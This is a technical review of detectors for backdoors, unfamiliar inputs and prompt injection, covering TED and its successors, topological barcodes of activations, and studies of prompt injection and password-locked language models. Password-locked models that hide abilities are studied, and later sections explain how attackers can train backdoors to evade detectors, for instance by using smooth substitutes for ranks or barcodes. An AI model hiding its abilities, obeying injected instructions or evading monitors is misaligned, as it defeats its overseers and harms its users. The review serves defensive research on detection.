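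These p-values do not show how well the score would work on a single image, because even a faint difference becomes significant in large enough groups. Brightness might also explain some of the results. Handwritten digits have a mostly black background, and in the first layer, doubling an image's brightness doubles every connection strength and quadruples the variance. Yeh and Yang did not compare their test with average brightness or any other detector.

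In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Datta, Hennig and colleagues treated each image's activation vector in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 as a point, instead of building an activation graph, and computed barcodes for random batches of 150 images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average length of the 0-bars was between 1.53 and 1.72 in 95% of batches of new CIFAR-10 images. For CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, the range was 2.27 to 2.46. For a digit classifier, the gap between familiar digits and other handwritten characters was smaller but clear. The lengths of the 1-bars overlapped too much to be useful.

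Their explanation is that a trained network clusters familiar images tightly but leaves unfamiliar ones more spread out. The average length of the 0-bars measures this spread, but it would not reveal a single unfamiliar image in a batch of familiar ones. If that image lengthened one of the 149 edges from 1.6 to 2.4, the average would rise by only about 0.005, far less than the normal variation between batches. Datta and colleagues give no detection rates and do not compare their method with other detectors.

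### Standard benchmarks and larger networks

Other detectors also measure how far an input is from familiar ones, but they score one image at a time and don't use a barcode. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under common conditions in *OpenOOD v1.5*. None was topological, and no one appears to have published a result for a topological score on this benchmark. On a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary confidence had an average AUC of 0.907 on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training activations reached 0.930. ViM, which combines the network's outputs with the part of the activation vector that is unusual for the training data, reached 0.935.

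In Lacombe and colleagues' experiment, topological uncertainty had an average AUC of 0.726 and confidence 0.395 on digits, house numbers and textures, the three sets that both studies used. The results are not directly comparable with the benchmark's, because Lacombe and colleagues used a smaller network and the benchmark average also includes scenes. But the benchmark shows that confidence can be a much stronger baseline than it was in their experiment. The nearest-neighbour detector also averaged 0.906 on CIFAR-100 and another set of similar photographs while scoring each image separately, whereas Datta and colleagues needed batches of 150 for their test on CIFAR-100.

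The Mahalanobis detector is the method most similar to topological uncertainty. It measures how far an input's activations are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction. It uses the raw activations, so it retains information about which neurons are active. On the four easier CIFAR-10 sets, its AUC was 0.897 with the second-to-last layer alone, but only 0.739 when it combined several layers. This result suggests that adding layers can make a detector worse, although Lacombe and colleagues argue for examining the whole network instead of just its final layer.

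Better networks have made some of these tests almost trivial. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), published the same year as topological uncertainty, reports that the Mahalanobis detector separated CIFAR-10 from textures with an AUC of 0.9997 and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The network had 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and using its confidence as the score gave an AUC of 0.996. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 and no false positives for CIFAR-10 against MNIST, using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On the same pair, topological uncertainty falsely flagged a quarter of normal images.

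Activation graphs have two further problems in larger networks. Datta and colleagues point out that graphs built from pairs of adjacent layers cannot represent skip connections. These carry information past one or more layers, and many modern networks have them, including ResNets and most language models. The second problem is speed. Lacombe and colleagues needed up to 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor to load the graph for one pair of layers with 784 and 512 neurons, and another 0.03 seconds to find its tree. They expected better software to cut the loading time considerably, but a pair of layers with 4,096 neurons each has about 42 times as many connections.

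## Following an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), unlike topological uncertainty, is an input monitor designed specifically for backdoors. In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a triggered image is close to images of its true class in early layers and close to images of the attacker's target class in later ones. For example, if a trigger makes a digit classifier read a 9 as a 0, the marked 9 still resembles other 9s in the early layers, and its activations move towards those of the 0s only later. An ordinary 0 tends to stay near other 0s throughout.

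### How TED scores an input

TED needs a small set of clean images from every class. It then works in four steps:

1. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
2. At each layer, sort all the clean images by the distance between their activations and the input's.
3. Record the position of the first clean image that belongs to the predicted class. This is the input's rank at that layer.
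4. Collect the ranks into a vector and flag the input if the vector is unusual compared with those of the clean images.

In the last step, TED uses principal component analysis to find the main ways the clean images' ranks vary together. The defender usually sets the threshold so that 5% of the clean images exceed it.

Suppose the defender has 12 clean images, four each of the digits 0, 4 and 9. In the first layer, the clean images nearest to a marked 9 are, in order, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 4 and 0. The network's final answer is 0, so the rank is 7. Repeating this at every layer might give the following ranks:

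| Layer | Ordinary 0 | Marked 9, classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

If a typical clean image has the ranks (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), the ordinary 0 is at a distance of 1 from it, and the marked 9 is at a distance of √(5² + 7² + 5² + 2² + 0²) = √103, or about 10.1. TED's real score is more elaborate, but the example shows why it uses several layers. Both images have a rank of 1 in the last layer, so that rank alone can't distinguish them.

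### Why the ranks are called topological

Mo and colleagues call their method topological because it uses neighbourhoods instead of distances. Layers have different numbers of neurons, so a distance of 5 might be small in one layer and large in another. Neighbours' ranks are easier to compare across layers. They also point out that the balls around each activation define a topology, the mathematical structure that specifies which points are close to a given point.

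The ranks are not topological in the strict sense. Continuously stretching a space never changes its topology, but it can change which neighbour is nearest. For three points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, the middle point is nearer to the left one. Stretching the left part of the line and squeezing the right part can move the points to 0, 5 and 6, and the middle point is then nearer to the right one.

TED does not use persistent homology, so its success is not evidence that barcodes detect backdoors. It depends on where the input lies relative to clean images with known labels, which is information that a barcode discards. TED has more in common with the nearest-neighbour detectors for OOD inputs, which also compare one input at a time with stored activations.

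### Results on ordinary and specialised backdoors

Mo and colleagues designed a difficult backdoor, called SSDT ("source-specific and dynamic-trigger"), to show the weaknesses of earlier monitors. Its trigger works only on images from one class and has a different pattern for every image. They tested the backdoor on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB German road signs, which fall into 43 classes. They gave TED about 20 clean images per class.

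The table compares TED with Beatrix, the best of the four other monitors in the test. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between activations. An inactive trigger is a trigger pattern on an image from a class that the backdoor does not affect.

| Images | Monitor | Active triggers caught | Clean images flagged | Inactive triggers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | TED | 100% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
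| MNIST | Beatrix | 82.5% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | TED | 100% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Beatrix | 90.0% | 4.2% | 46.7% |
| GTSRB | TED | 100% | 4.6% | 0.9% |
| GTSRB | Beatrix | 100% | 4.1% | 62.6% |

The paper counts alarms on inactive triggers as false positives, and TED's whole advantage on road signs comes from this choice. An operator might not consider these alarms false, because someone who sends an image with a trigger pattern is probably attempting an attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, TED also caught more of the active triggers.

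TED was about as good as specialised detectors on the attacks they were built for. Against an earlier dynamic-trigger attack, it caught 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98.0% of triggered road signs, compared with 99.0% and 99.8% for Beatrix. Against TaCT, which affects one class and uses a fixed trigger, it caught 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with a false positive rate of 0.75%. SCAn, which was designed for TaCT, caught the same share with a false positive rate of 0.47%.

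TED also worked on larger image collections. With 200 clean images per class, it had an AUC of 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 0.930 on the faces of 83 public figures. The choice of layers mattered more in a small network. On a four-layer classifier with a backdoor that combines features of ordinary images, TED had an AUC of 0.742 when it used only the convolutional layers and 0.985 when it used all layers.

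TED was less successful on text. Mo and colleagues tested two backdoors in BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise toxic tweets. TED caught 92% and 95% of the triggered texts, but it also flagged 21% and 19% of the normal ones. These false positive rates were still lower than those of the other two detectors tested, which ranged from 21% to 66%.

The small number of classes may be part of the reason. If a classifier has two classes with 20 clean samples each, the nearest sample from the predicted class would rank about second on average even if the ordering were random. With 43 classes of the same size, it would rank about 41st, so a triggered input has much more room to stand out. For the text experiments, Mo and colleagues recorded the ranks of several neighbours instead of one. The problem is more basic for a chatbot that writes free text, because it does not assign each prompt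 to a class.

TED also produces false alarms on models with no backdoor, where a threshold set to reject 5% of normal inputs still rejects about that many. Mo and colleagues tried a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, four standard deviations above the average score of clean inputs. This threshold flagged only 0.7% of normal images on a clean model and still caught 92.4% of triggered images on a backdoored one.

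### The first tests against an informed attacker

An adaptive attacker knows how a detector works and designs the backdoor to avoid it. Mo and colleagues tested TED against such an attacker by training a backdoored digit classifier with three different penalties, all meant to make triggered activations resemble those of the attacker's chosen class. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time, but TED caught every triggered image, with an AUC of 0.99.

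They also mislabelled some of the clean training images, so that triggered images would have more ordinary-looking neighbours. TED detected every triggered image until more than 20% of the class was mislabelled. At 50%, it detected only half of them, but the network also misclassified half the normal images of the affected class, which a buyer would notice.

Mo and colleagues argue that TED is hard to attack because ranks are not differentiable. Training follows gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights would affect a score. A rank stays the same and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. But ranks are calculated from distances, which change smoothly. An attacker who brings triggered activations close enough to those of the chosen class will improve the ranks without differentiating the ranks themselves.

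The three penalties already used this indirect route, so their failure is some evidence for TED. The evidence is limited because the experiments used only MNIST and tested each penalty at only one weight relative to the main training objective. One of the penalties covered only the early layers, and the triggered images still had unusual ranks in the middle layers. The paper acknowledges that an attack could succeed if it kept triggered activations among those of the chosen class in every layer.

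### Attacks that blur the difference

Later tests used two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which other researchers had designed to defeat detectors that rely on triggered and normal inputs forming separate groups in the activations. The attacker arranges the poisoned training data so that the groups overlap. Neither attack was tailored to TED, but both weakened it considerably. Le and colleagues gave TED 20 clean CIFAR-10 images per class and measured AUCs of 0.84 on Adap-Patch and 0.76 on Adap-Blend. The attacks worked on only about 87% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for a simple patch, but on road signs both worked more than 99% of the time.

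TED can also miss backdoors that do not come from poisoned training data. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study backdoors inserted during quantisation, the rounding of weights to save memory. They report that TED caught between 0.02% and 93% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and dataset.

*TED-LaST* (2025) modifies TED to deal with adaptive attacks. It tracks the ranks separately for each label, so that an input classified as a 0 has to look normal for a 0, not just for a digit. It also gives some layers more weight than others, since a subtle backdoor may leave clear traces in only a few. The paper reports that, with a threshold allowing 5% false positives, these changes made Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend detectable again and also caught a stronger attack introduced in the paper. The tests used CIFAR-10,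 road signs and 100 ImageNet classes.

*TED-LaST* uses 200 clean images per class, ten times as many as TED used on CIFAR-10. The attacks it was tested against aim to reduce the separation between normal and triggered activations in general, and none was optimised against TED-LaST itself.

### TED++ and the return of distance

Le and colleagues found a different weakness. TED gives a triggered activation a perfect rank when its nearest neighbour is from the predicted class, even if it is far from the activations of all the clean images.

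TED++ therefore adds a distance check at each layer. It measures the spread of nearby clean activations from the same class and uses this as the radius of a "tube" around them. If the input's nearest clean neighbour from the predicted class is farther than the radius, the input gets the worst possible rank. Otherwise it keeps its ordinary rank.

In the example with 12 clean images, suppose that the clean 0s are within 3 units of each other at some layer, and a triggered image is 8 units from the nearest clean 0 but even farther from the 4s and 9s. TED gives the triggered image a rank of 1, and TED++ gives it a rank of 12. The change goes against part of the original argument for TED, which was that ranks would be more reliable than distances.

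The table gives some of the AUCs on CIFAR-10. WaNet is an attack that slightly warps the whole image.

| Attack | TED, 20 clean images per class | TED++, 20 per class | TED, 5 per class | TED++, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SSDT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| TaCT | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
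| WaNet | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Average of nine attacks | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

With only two clean images per class, the average fell to 0.69 for TED but stayed at 0.95 for TED++. On road signs, TED++ raised TED's average from 0.95 to 0.98 with 20 images per class and from 0.65 to 0.88 with two. TED++ also works to some extent when the defender has no clean images for some classes. It replaces a missing class with the most probable class that has images. With 40% of the classes missing, its average AUC was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on road signs.

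These experiments were probably very small. Every CIFAR-10 AUC in the comparison of TED and TED++ is a multiple of 1/2,500, which is what a test with 50 triggered and 50 normal images would produce. An AUC of 0.76 from such a test has a standard error of about 0.05. Some results look noisy, such as TED's AUC on WaNet, which was 0.76 with ten clean images per class but 0.97 with five.

Le and colleagues report F1 scores but not false positive rates. The F1 score combines the share of triggered images caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the tests had 50 triggered and 50 normal images, the F1 score of 0.891 for TED++ on Adap-Blend means that it caught 49 triggered images and wrongly flagged 11 normal ones, a false positive rate of 22%. For SSDT, the score of 0.917 means that it caught all 50 and wrongly flagged nine, despite an AUC of 0.998. A different threshold could have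 reduced these false alarms, but the defender has to choose it using a handful of clean images. Le and colleagues also overstate the average F1 score of TED++ on CIFAR-10, giving it as 0.958 when the nine individual scores average 0.921.

The detection and false positive rates that Mo and colleagues originally reported for TED against TaCT on CIFAR-10 imply an AUC of at least 0.98, but Le and colleagues measured 0.74 with the same number of clean images per class. Two researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The teams may have trained the backdoored networks differently or monitored different layers. The difference suggests that TED's performance depends heavily on details that a defender does not control.

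Le and colleagues argue that a poisoned input's path through the network "inherently differs" from that of a normal one, and that nobody has managed to make the two perfectly inseparable. This is partly convincing, because a marked 9 starts out as a 9 and the network has to turn it into a 0 at some layer. But an attacker only needs that change to look like ordinary variation, for example by making it happen in layers where normal images also have neighbours from many classes. None of the nine attacks in the tests was designed to evade TED++, so its high scores don't show how well it would detect one that was.

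### Training against a detector

TED's history illustrates how, once a detector is public, an attacker who controls training can train the network to keep the detector's score low while staying accurate and responding to the trigger. This is easiest if the score is differentiable. Otherwise, the attacker can use a smooth substitute, such as a distance in place of a rank, or make triggered activations resemble normal ones.

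Persistent homology has the same problem. The ends of its bars depend on distances between points, so small movements of the points change the bars smoothly as long as the order of those distances stays the same. Mean death, total persistence and persistent entropy are therefore differentiable almost everywhere, with exceptions where distances tie. The number of bars changes in jumps, but an attacker can still reduce it by shrinking bars until they vanish. Hu and colleagues' trigger search already follows gradients of bar lengths, and an attacker could use the same method to make a backdoored network's barcodes look normal.

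An attacker deterred by the computation needed to recompute barcodes throughout training could work with small batches, or use only the 0-bars, which require just a spanning tree. The attacker could also imitate normal activations closely enough without computing barcodes, since the stability theorem implies that the barcodes would then be close too.

How serious the threat is depends on what the attacker controls. A contractor who trains the whole network can add any penalty to the training loss. Someone who can only add images to a public dataset has to influence the activations indirectly, as Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend do. Keeping the clean reference images secret offers limited protection if the attacker has similar images. Keeping the choice of layers or the combination of detectors secret may help more, although an attacker who imitates normal activations in every layer does not need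 to know either.

No one appears to have published a test of a persistent-homology detector on image models whose backdoors were trained to evade it. The correlation scanner, topological uncertainty and the batch tests for OOD images all lack such a test, and the robustness test of Fay and colleagues concerns prompt injection in language models. The published detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. A useful experiment would train backdoored networks with the detector's score as a penalty, at several strengths, and report each network's accuracy on normal images, how often the trigger works, and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. Evasion might have drawbacks for the attacker, such as making the backdoor unreliable.

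## Clouds of activations in large language models

TED compares each input with clean examples of the class that the model predicts, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes free text. A barcode computed from the activations of many prompts doesn't need classes. Fay and colleagues used such barcodes in the largest topological study of attacks on language models so far, published at ICLR in 2026. They examined six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters and two kinds of attack, indirect prompt injection and password-locking. Their classifiers made no mistakes, but this result comes from batch tests on thousands of prompts at a time. They also describe a pattern common to both attacks, which they call topological compression, though it is much more consistent for prompt injection than for password-locking.

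### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and any documents it needs as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in a web page, document or email. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a user's latest emails may follow an instruction in one of them to send a confidential figure to an outside address.

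Unlike a backdoor, a prompt injection does not change the model's weights or training data. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use the term task drift for any departure from the user's task that outside data causes, and treat it as a security failure even if the hidden instruction is harmless in itself. Real products have had this weakness. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, cite a vulnerability notice that Microsoft issued in 2025 for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant.

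The prompts for the topological study came from TaskTracker, a dataset and toolkit released with *Get my drift?*. Its test set has more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a passage of text. The passage is ordinary in clean examples, but in poisoned ones Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted another request at its beginning, middle or end. The inserted requests include programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

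TaskTracker adds a sentence to each prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, then records the activations at the last token. The activations should therefore reflect which tasks the model has accepted, not just what the passage is about. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a detector may work well without the added sentence, but the sentence affects how to interpret the clouds. With it, two prompts are probably close together if they lead the model to list similar requests.

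TaskTracker also includes a linear probe that classifies one prompt at a time. It uses the difference between the activations after the whole prompt and those after the user's request alone. On Mistral 7B, its AUC rose from 0.70 in the first layer tested to 0.999 in the deepest two. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe without any jailbreaks or malicious instructions, then tested it on injections that included both.

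### From prompts to a perfect score

Fay and colleagues analysed each layer separately:

1. Draw 64 random groups of 4,096 clean activation vectors and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones.
2. Compute the 0-bars and 1-bars of each group, and reduce each barcode to 41 numbers.
3. Discard numbers that are strongly correlated with one already kept. For Mistral 7B, this left between four and nine, depending on the layer.
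4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the barcodes and test it on the other 30%.

For Mistral 7B, accuracy and AUC on the test barcodes were 1.00 in all five layers examined, from the first to the last. The results for the other five models were similar.

The team then measured each input's influence on the classifier using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The mean death of the 0-bars and the number of loops had the most influence. A high mean death and few loops pushed the prediction towards "poisoned".

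### Topological compression

*Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, described attacks as compressing the shape of the activations. "Compression" here means fewer topological features, even though the poisoned activations are usually farther apart than the clean ones. A clean cloud has many small loops of similar length, while a poisoned one has fewer loops, which form at larger scales and last longer.

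The table shows the change from clean to poisoned prompts in three of the models. A positive shift in birth means that loops form at a larger scale for poisoned prompts.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B: loops | Llama 3 8B: mean birth | Mistral 7B: loops | Mistral 7B: mean birth | Phi-3 3.8B: loops | Phi-3 3.8B: mean birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −87 | +0.0005 | −4 | −0.0004 | −4 | −0.0011 |
| 8 | −80 | +0.06 | −119 | +0.03 | −59 | +0.45 |
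| 16 | −18 | +0.32 | −155 | +0.24 | −49 | +1.78 |
| 24 | −80 | +0.99 | −154 | +0.57 | −117 | +6.20 |
| 32 | −192 | +18.34 | −166 | +14.74 | +136 | +1.01 |

The pattern is fairly consistent, with a clear exception in the last layer of Phi-3, where poisoned prompts produced 136 more loops than clean ones. The poisoned prompts also had higher persistent entropy in that layer, so their cloud was more complex by both measures. In the first layer of Mistral and Phi-3, loops formed very slightly earlier in the poisoned clouds. The loop counts in the table are averages whose exact values are all multiples of 1/300, so they probably come from 300 barcodes per condition, not the 64 used for classification.

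The loops of poisoned prompts may have formed later and lasted longer simply because the poisoned clouds were bigger. Enlarging a cloud uniformly multiplies the scale at which its loops form and how long they last by the same factor. In the last layer of Mistral, the loops of poisoned prompts formed 14.7 later on average and lasted 0.32 longer, about 2% of the delay. When Fay and colleagues later ran the same model on emails, they found a similar ratio, with typical loops lasting for about 3% of the scale at which they formed.

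The lower entropy may likewise follow from the smaller number of loops. In layer 16 of Mistral, poisoned prompts lowered the entropy by 0.19 and the number of loops by 155. A fall from 880 loops to 725 would lower the entropy by that much even if their lengths were as evenly distributed as before. But uniform enlargement doesn't change the number of loops, so it can't explain the fall. The fall is therefore the best evidence that the attack changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size.

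Fay and colleagues also used two measures that don't require a barcode. One was the average cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They applied it to the change in activations that each passage caused. In the deeper layers, these changes usually varied more in direction for poisoned prompts than for clean ones. In the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, the largest model, they varied less for poisoned prompts.

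The other measure compared how much the 30 nearest neighbours of each prompt's vector varied along their main direction with how much they varied along all other directions. In early layers, clean prompts varied more evenly across directions than poisoned ones. Around the middle layers of the smaller Llama 3 model, poisoned prompts varied more evenly than clean ones if the model executed or ignored the hidden request, and less evenly if it refused. The shape of a batch of attacks may therefore depend on how many of them the model refuses. The team chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest gap between clean and poisoned prompts, which probably exaggerated the difference somewhat.

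### Why the perfect score is easy to achieve

The classifier labels a whole group of prompts at once, so its accuracy does not measure how well it would detect a single poisoned prompt. In the same study, Fay and colleagues trained several linear methods on individual activation vectors from 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts, and these methods did well on single prompts. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread, had an accuracy of 0.995 in the first layer and 1.000 in the other four.

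The paper concludes that barcodes generally outperform linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the barcode classifier used 4,096 prompts for each decision, while the linear classifiers used one. Even a poor linear classifier would do well with that many prompts. The weakest one in the comparison was a logistic regression on activations reduced to 128 numbers, which had an accuracy of 0.6225 in layer 8. If it classified 4,096 prompts and its errors were independent and equally common for both kinds of prompt, it would get about 2,550 right, with a standard deviation of 31. A majority vote would fail only if that number fell to 2,048, 16 standard deviations lower.

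In a separate test on Mistral, smaller groups of 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification in layers 16 and 32, but classification was harder in layer 1. Larger groups made barcodes of the same kind more alike, with little further gain beyond about 1,000 prompts.

Fay and colleagues split the barcodes into training and test sets, but not the prompts behind them, so the two sets also shared most of their prompts. If half of the 62,000 examples are clean, there are about 31,000 prompts of each kind, and each prompt would appear in more than eight of the 64 groups of 4,096 on average. With about 45 training groups of each kind, more than 99% of the prompts in a test group would also be in at least one training group. Even with 62,000 prompts of each kind, the figure would be about 95%.

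The classifier therefore had to recognise new random samples from the same two collections. Once the samples are large enough to average out most of the sampling noise, almost any consistent difference between the collections is enough to tell them apart. Cookery questions and legal questions might be just as easy to distinguish. For cosine distance and neighbourhood shape, Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with other clean prompts and poisoned prompts with other poisoned prompts. These checks help rule out random sampling as the cause of a difference, but not the subject matter of the prompts.

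TaskTracker's poisoned prompts differ from its clean ones in at least two ordinary ways. They contain an extra request, and these requests come from several quite different sources, such as programming exercises or harmful questions. The activations were recorded as the model prepared to list its requests, so more varied requests could spread the activations out even without an attack. A good control would be a set of clean prompts in which the user openly makes the same extra requests. If their cloud had the same shape, the barcode would be reflecting the variety of tasks rather than an attack.

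The other difference is length, since inserting a request makes a prompt longer. Abdelnabi and colleagues included clean passages of very different lengths so that length would be a poor guide to whether any one prompt was poisoned. This precaution is less effective when a test compares batches of prompts. Suppose clean prompts average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and an injection adds 20 words. Length would then distinguish single prompts with an AUC of only about 0.56, but the average lengths of 4,096 clean prompts and 4,096 poisoned ones would differ by about nine standard errors.

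The early appearance of the signal, which Fay and colleagues present as a strength, may be a reason for caution, because the first layer has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt into a meaning. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their probe on clean passages that contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but phrased as a natural part of the text. On the smallest Phi-3 model, the probe's AUC was only 0.62 and 0.58 in the first two layers tested, but at least 0.989 in the three deeper ones. The early layers apparently contained little information about whether a question was an instruction. Repeating this test with barcodes would show whether the topological signal in early layers has the same limitation.

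### Password-locked models

The password-locking experiment used only Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 wrote the 3,347 questions, which covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fay and colleagues removed any that the original models could not answer, so that a wrong answer from a locked model would reflect its training rather than a lack of knowledge. After password-locking each model, they recorded its activations on held-out questions with the password (the "elicited" state) and without it (the "locked" state). The barcode classifier again separated the two states perfectly.

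It is unclear how the team formed the groups. The paper describes applying the same analysis as for prompt injection, which uses 4,096 activations per group, but a held-out part of 3,347 questions can't provide 4,096 different prompts in either state. Sampling with replacement would fill the groups by repeating questions. For example, 4,096 random draws from 1,000 questions would include about 983 of them, so every group would contain nearly the whole set. The 64 barcodes for each state would then be nearly identical, which would make the two states' barcodes trivial to tell apart. Smaller groups would avoid this, but many of them would still share questions.

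The password itself could also explain the perfect score. Every elicited prompt contains it and no locked prompt does, and adding the same text to every prompt can change the activations of any language model. Fay and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same prompts to the original models, which had no hidden behaviour.

The changes are also less consistent in direction than those for prompt injection. The next table shows the change from the elicited state to the locked state, which counts as adversarial because the model hides its ability there.

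| Layer | Llama 3 8B: loops | Llama 3 8B: mean birth | Mistral 7B: loops | Mistral 7B: mean birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +0.01 | −27 | +0.01 |
| 8 | −28 | +0.34 | −14 | +0.19 |
| 16 | −135 | +0.05 | −11 | −0.04 |
| 24 | −62 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 32 | −28 | +0.98 | −9 | −14.65 |

Llama fits the proposed pattern, with fewer and later loops in the locked state in every layer. Mistral does not fit it, because its loops form earlier in the locked state from layer 16 onwards. In the last layer the shift is 14.65, almost exactly as large as the shift that prompt injection caused in the same layer of the original model, but in the opposite direction. Treating the elicited state as the adversarial one would not make both models fit, because Llama's results would then contradict the pattern in every layer.

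The mean death of the 0-bars also reverses direction after Mistral's first layer. In the four deeper layers, a high value indicated the elicited state, whereas for prompt injection it indicated an attack. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this change of sign and call the analysis "slightly less straightforward". A monitor trained on prompt injection to treat spread-out activations as suspicious could therefore flag this model when it answered honestly and miss it when it withheld information.

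The results for Llama also show that Shapley values can be hard to interpret. In layers 8, 16 and 32, a low mean death pushed the prediction towards "locked", although loops formed later in the locked state. This is surprising because Fay and colleagues argue that deaths of 0-bars and births of loops are closely linked. In a logistic regression with several related inputs, however, an input's coefficient can have the opposite sign to the difference in that input's average between the groups, because it partly corrects for the other inputs. The Shapley values explain how the classifier combined its inputs, which may not match how the clouds differ.

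### Emails written to evade detectors

Fay and colleagues also tested whether the pattern persists when attackers try to avoid detection. They used emails from LLMail-Inject, a public competition that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails intended to make an AI assistant send a message to an address the attacker chose. One successful entry read like a hurried note from a colleague. The 839 participants produced 208,095 different prompts, and they knew which defences they were facing, including TaskTracker's linear probe.

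The dataset has no matching clean emails, so Fay and colleagues generated 100 with a Phi-3 model and checked them by hand. They then computed barcodes from the activations in layer 16 of Mistral 7B:

| Measurement | Clean emails | Attack emails |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 0-bars | 64 | 50 |
| Mean death of 0-bars | 55.43 | 51.73 |
| Median death of 0-bars | 56.07 | 58.85 |
| Number of loops | 12 | 4 |
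| Median birth of loops | 69.36 | 84.92 |

Fay and colleagues interpret the smaller number of loops and their later births as the same compression, and conclude that it reflects "a fundamental property of adversarial influence". The experiment is far too small to support this. Each point in a cloud normally produces one 0-bar, so the barcodes appear to describe only about 64 clean emails and 50 attacks. A smaller cloud tends to have fewer loops, whatever the points represent. In a rough calculation that assumes loops occur independently and in proportion to the number of points, the clean emails would have at least 12 of the 16 loops by chance about one time in ten.

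The mean death of the 0-bars, the most informative measurement in the main experiment, moved in the opposite direction from that experiment. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack emails that were very close together, and argue that the median is a better guide because such outliers affect it less. Their explanation is plausible, since competitors often submitted many variations of one idea. But a detector that used the mean, based on the main experiment's results, would have rated these attacks as more normal than the clean emails.

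A difference between the two clouds could also come from writing style. One language model wrote all the clean emails, while many people wrote the attacks, using tricks such as foreign languages, disguised characters and fake formatting. Ordinary emails written by many people would be a better comparison.

The test is adaptive only in a limited sense, because the competitors attacked assistants based on another Phi-3 model and GPT-4o-mini, and none tried to make a barcode look normal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that about 29,000 of the distinct prompts made the assistant call its email tool, and only about 3,000 achieved the attacker's whole goal while evading the defences. A random sample of the entries would therefore consist mainly of unsuccessful attacks.

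The linear probe's task on the same dataset was harder because it had to classify each email separately. Abdelnabi and colleagues later reran it on the attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool. Depending on the underlying model, it detected 76.1% to 94.9% of 25,323 attacks from the first phase and 89.6% to 99.8% of 3,688 from the second, with no false alarms on the benign synthetic emails. Fay and colleagues give no detection rate for the topological method on these emails, and one can't be calculated from a single barcode of each kind.

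### Plotting one prompt across two layers

The study's other analysis computes barcodes from single prompts, so it could in principle lead to an input monitor. It plots each neuron position's activation in one layer against its activation in another. For Mistral, one prompt produces 4,096 points, and those for neurons whose activations barely change between the two layers lie close to a diagonal line.

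Fay and colleagues applied this to 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the smallest Phi-3 model, and compared the total persistence of the loops. In the early layers of Mistral, clean prompts had a higher average than poisoned ones. The difference shrank with depth and reversed near layer 12. In Llama, the reversal came around layer 15 or later. In Phi-3, clean prompts had the higher average throughout.

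These results are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, and the paper does not report how often the measurement would identify a single poisoned prompt. Two averages can differ clearly even when most individual values overlap. The team had the data to calculate an AUC for each pair of layers, which would have been the most direct test of a topological input monitor for prompt injection.

The team included two useful controls. The first rescaled each activation vector to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes differences in overall size. This reduced the gap between clean and poisoned prompts. In the earlier version, Fay and colleagues reported that the trend across layers disappeared after rescaling, so scale was probably responsible for the trend. They instead took the result as confirmation that the differences were "genuine shape changes rather than mere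 magnitude effects".

The other control also shuffled the neurons, so that a point no longer combined activations from the same neuron position in both layers. This further narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned prompts, so some of the signal that remained after rescaling depended on how individual activations changed between the two layers. The effect was clear for layers one or three apart but was mostly gone for layers ten apart.

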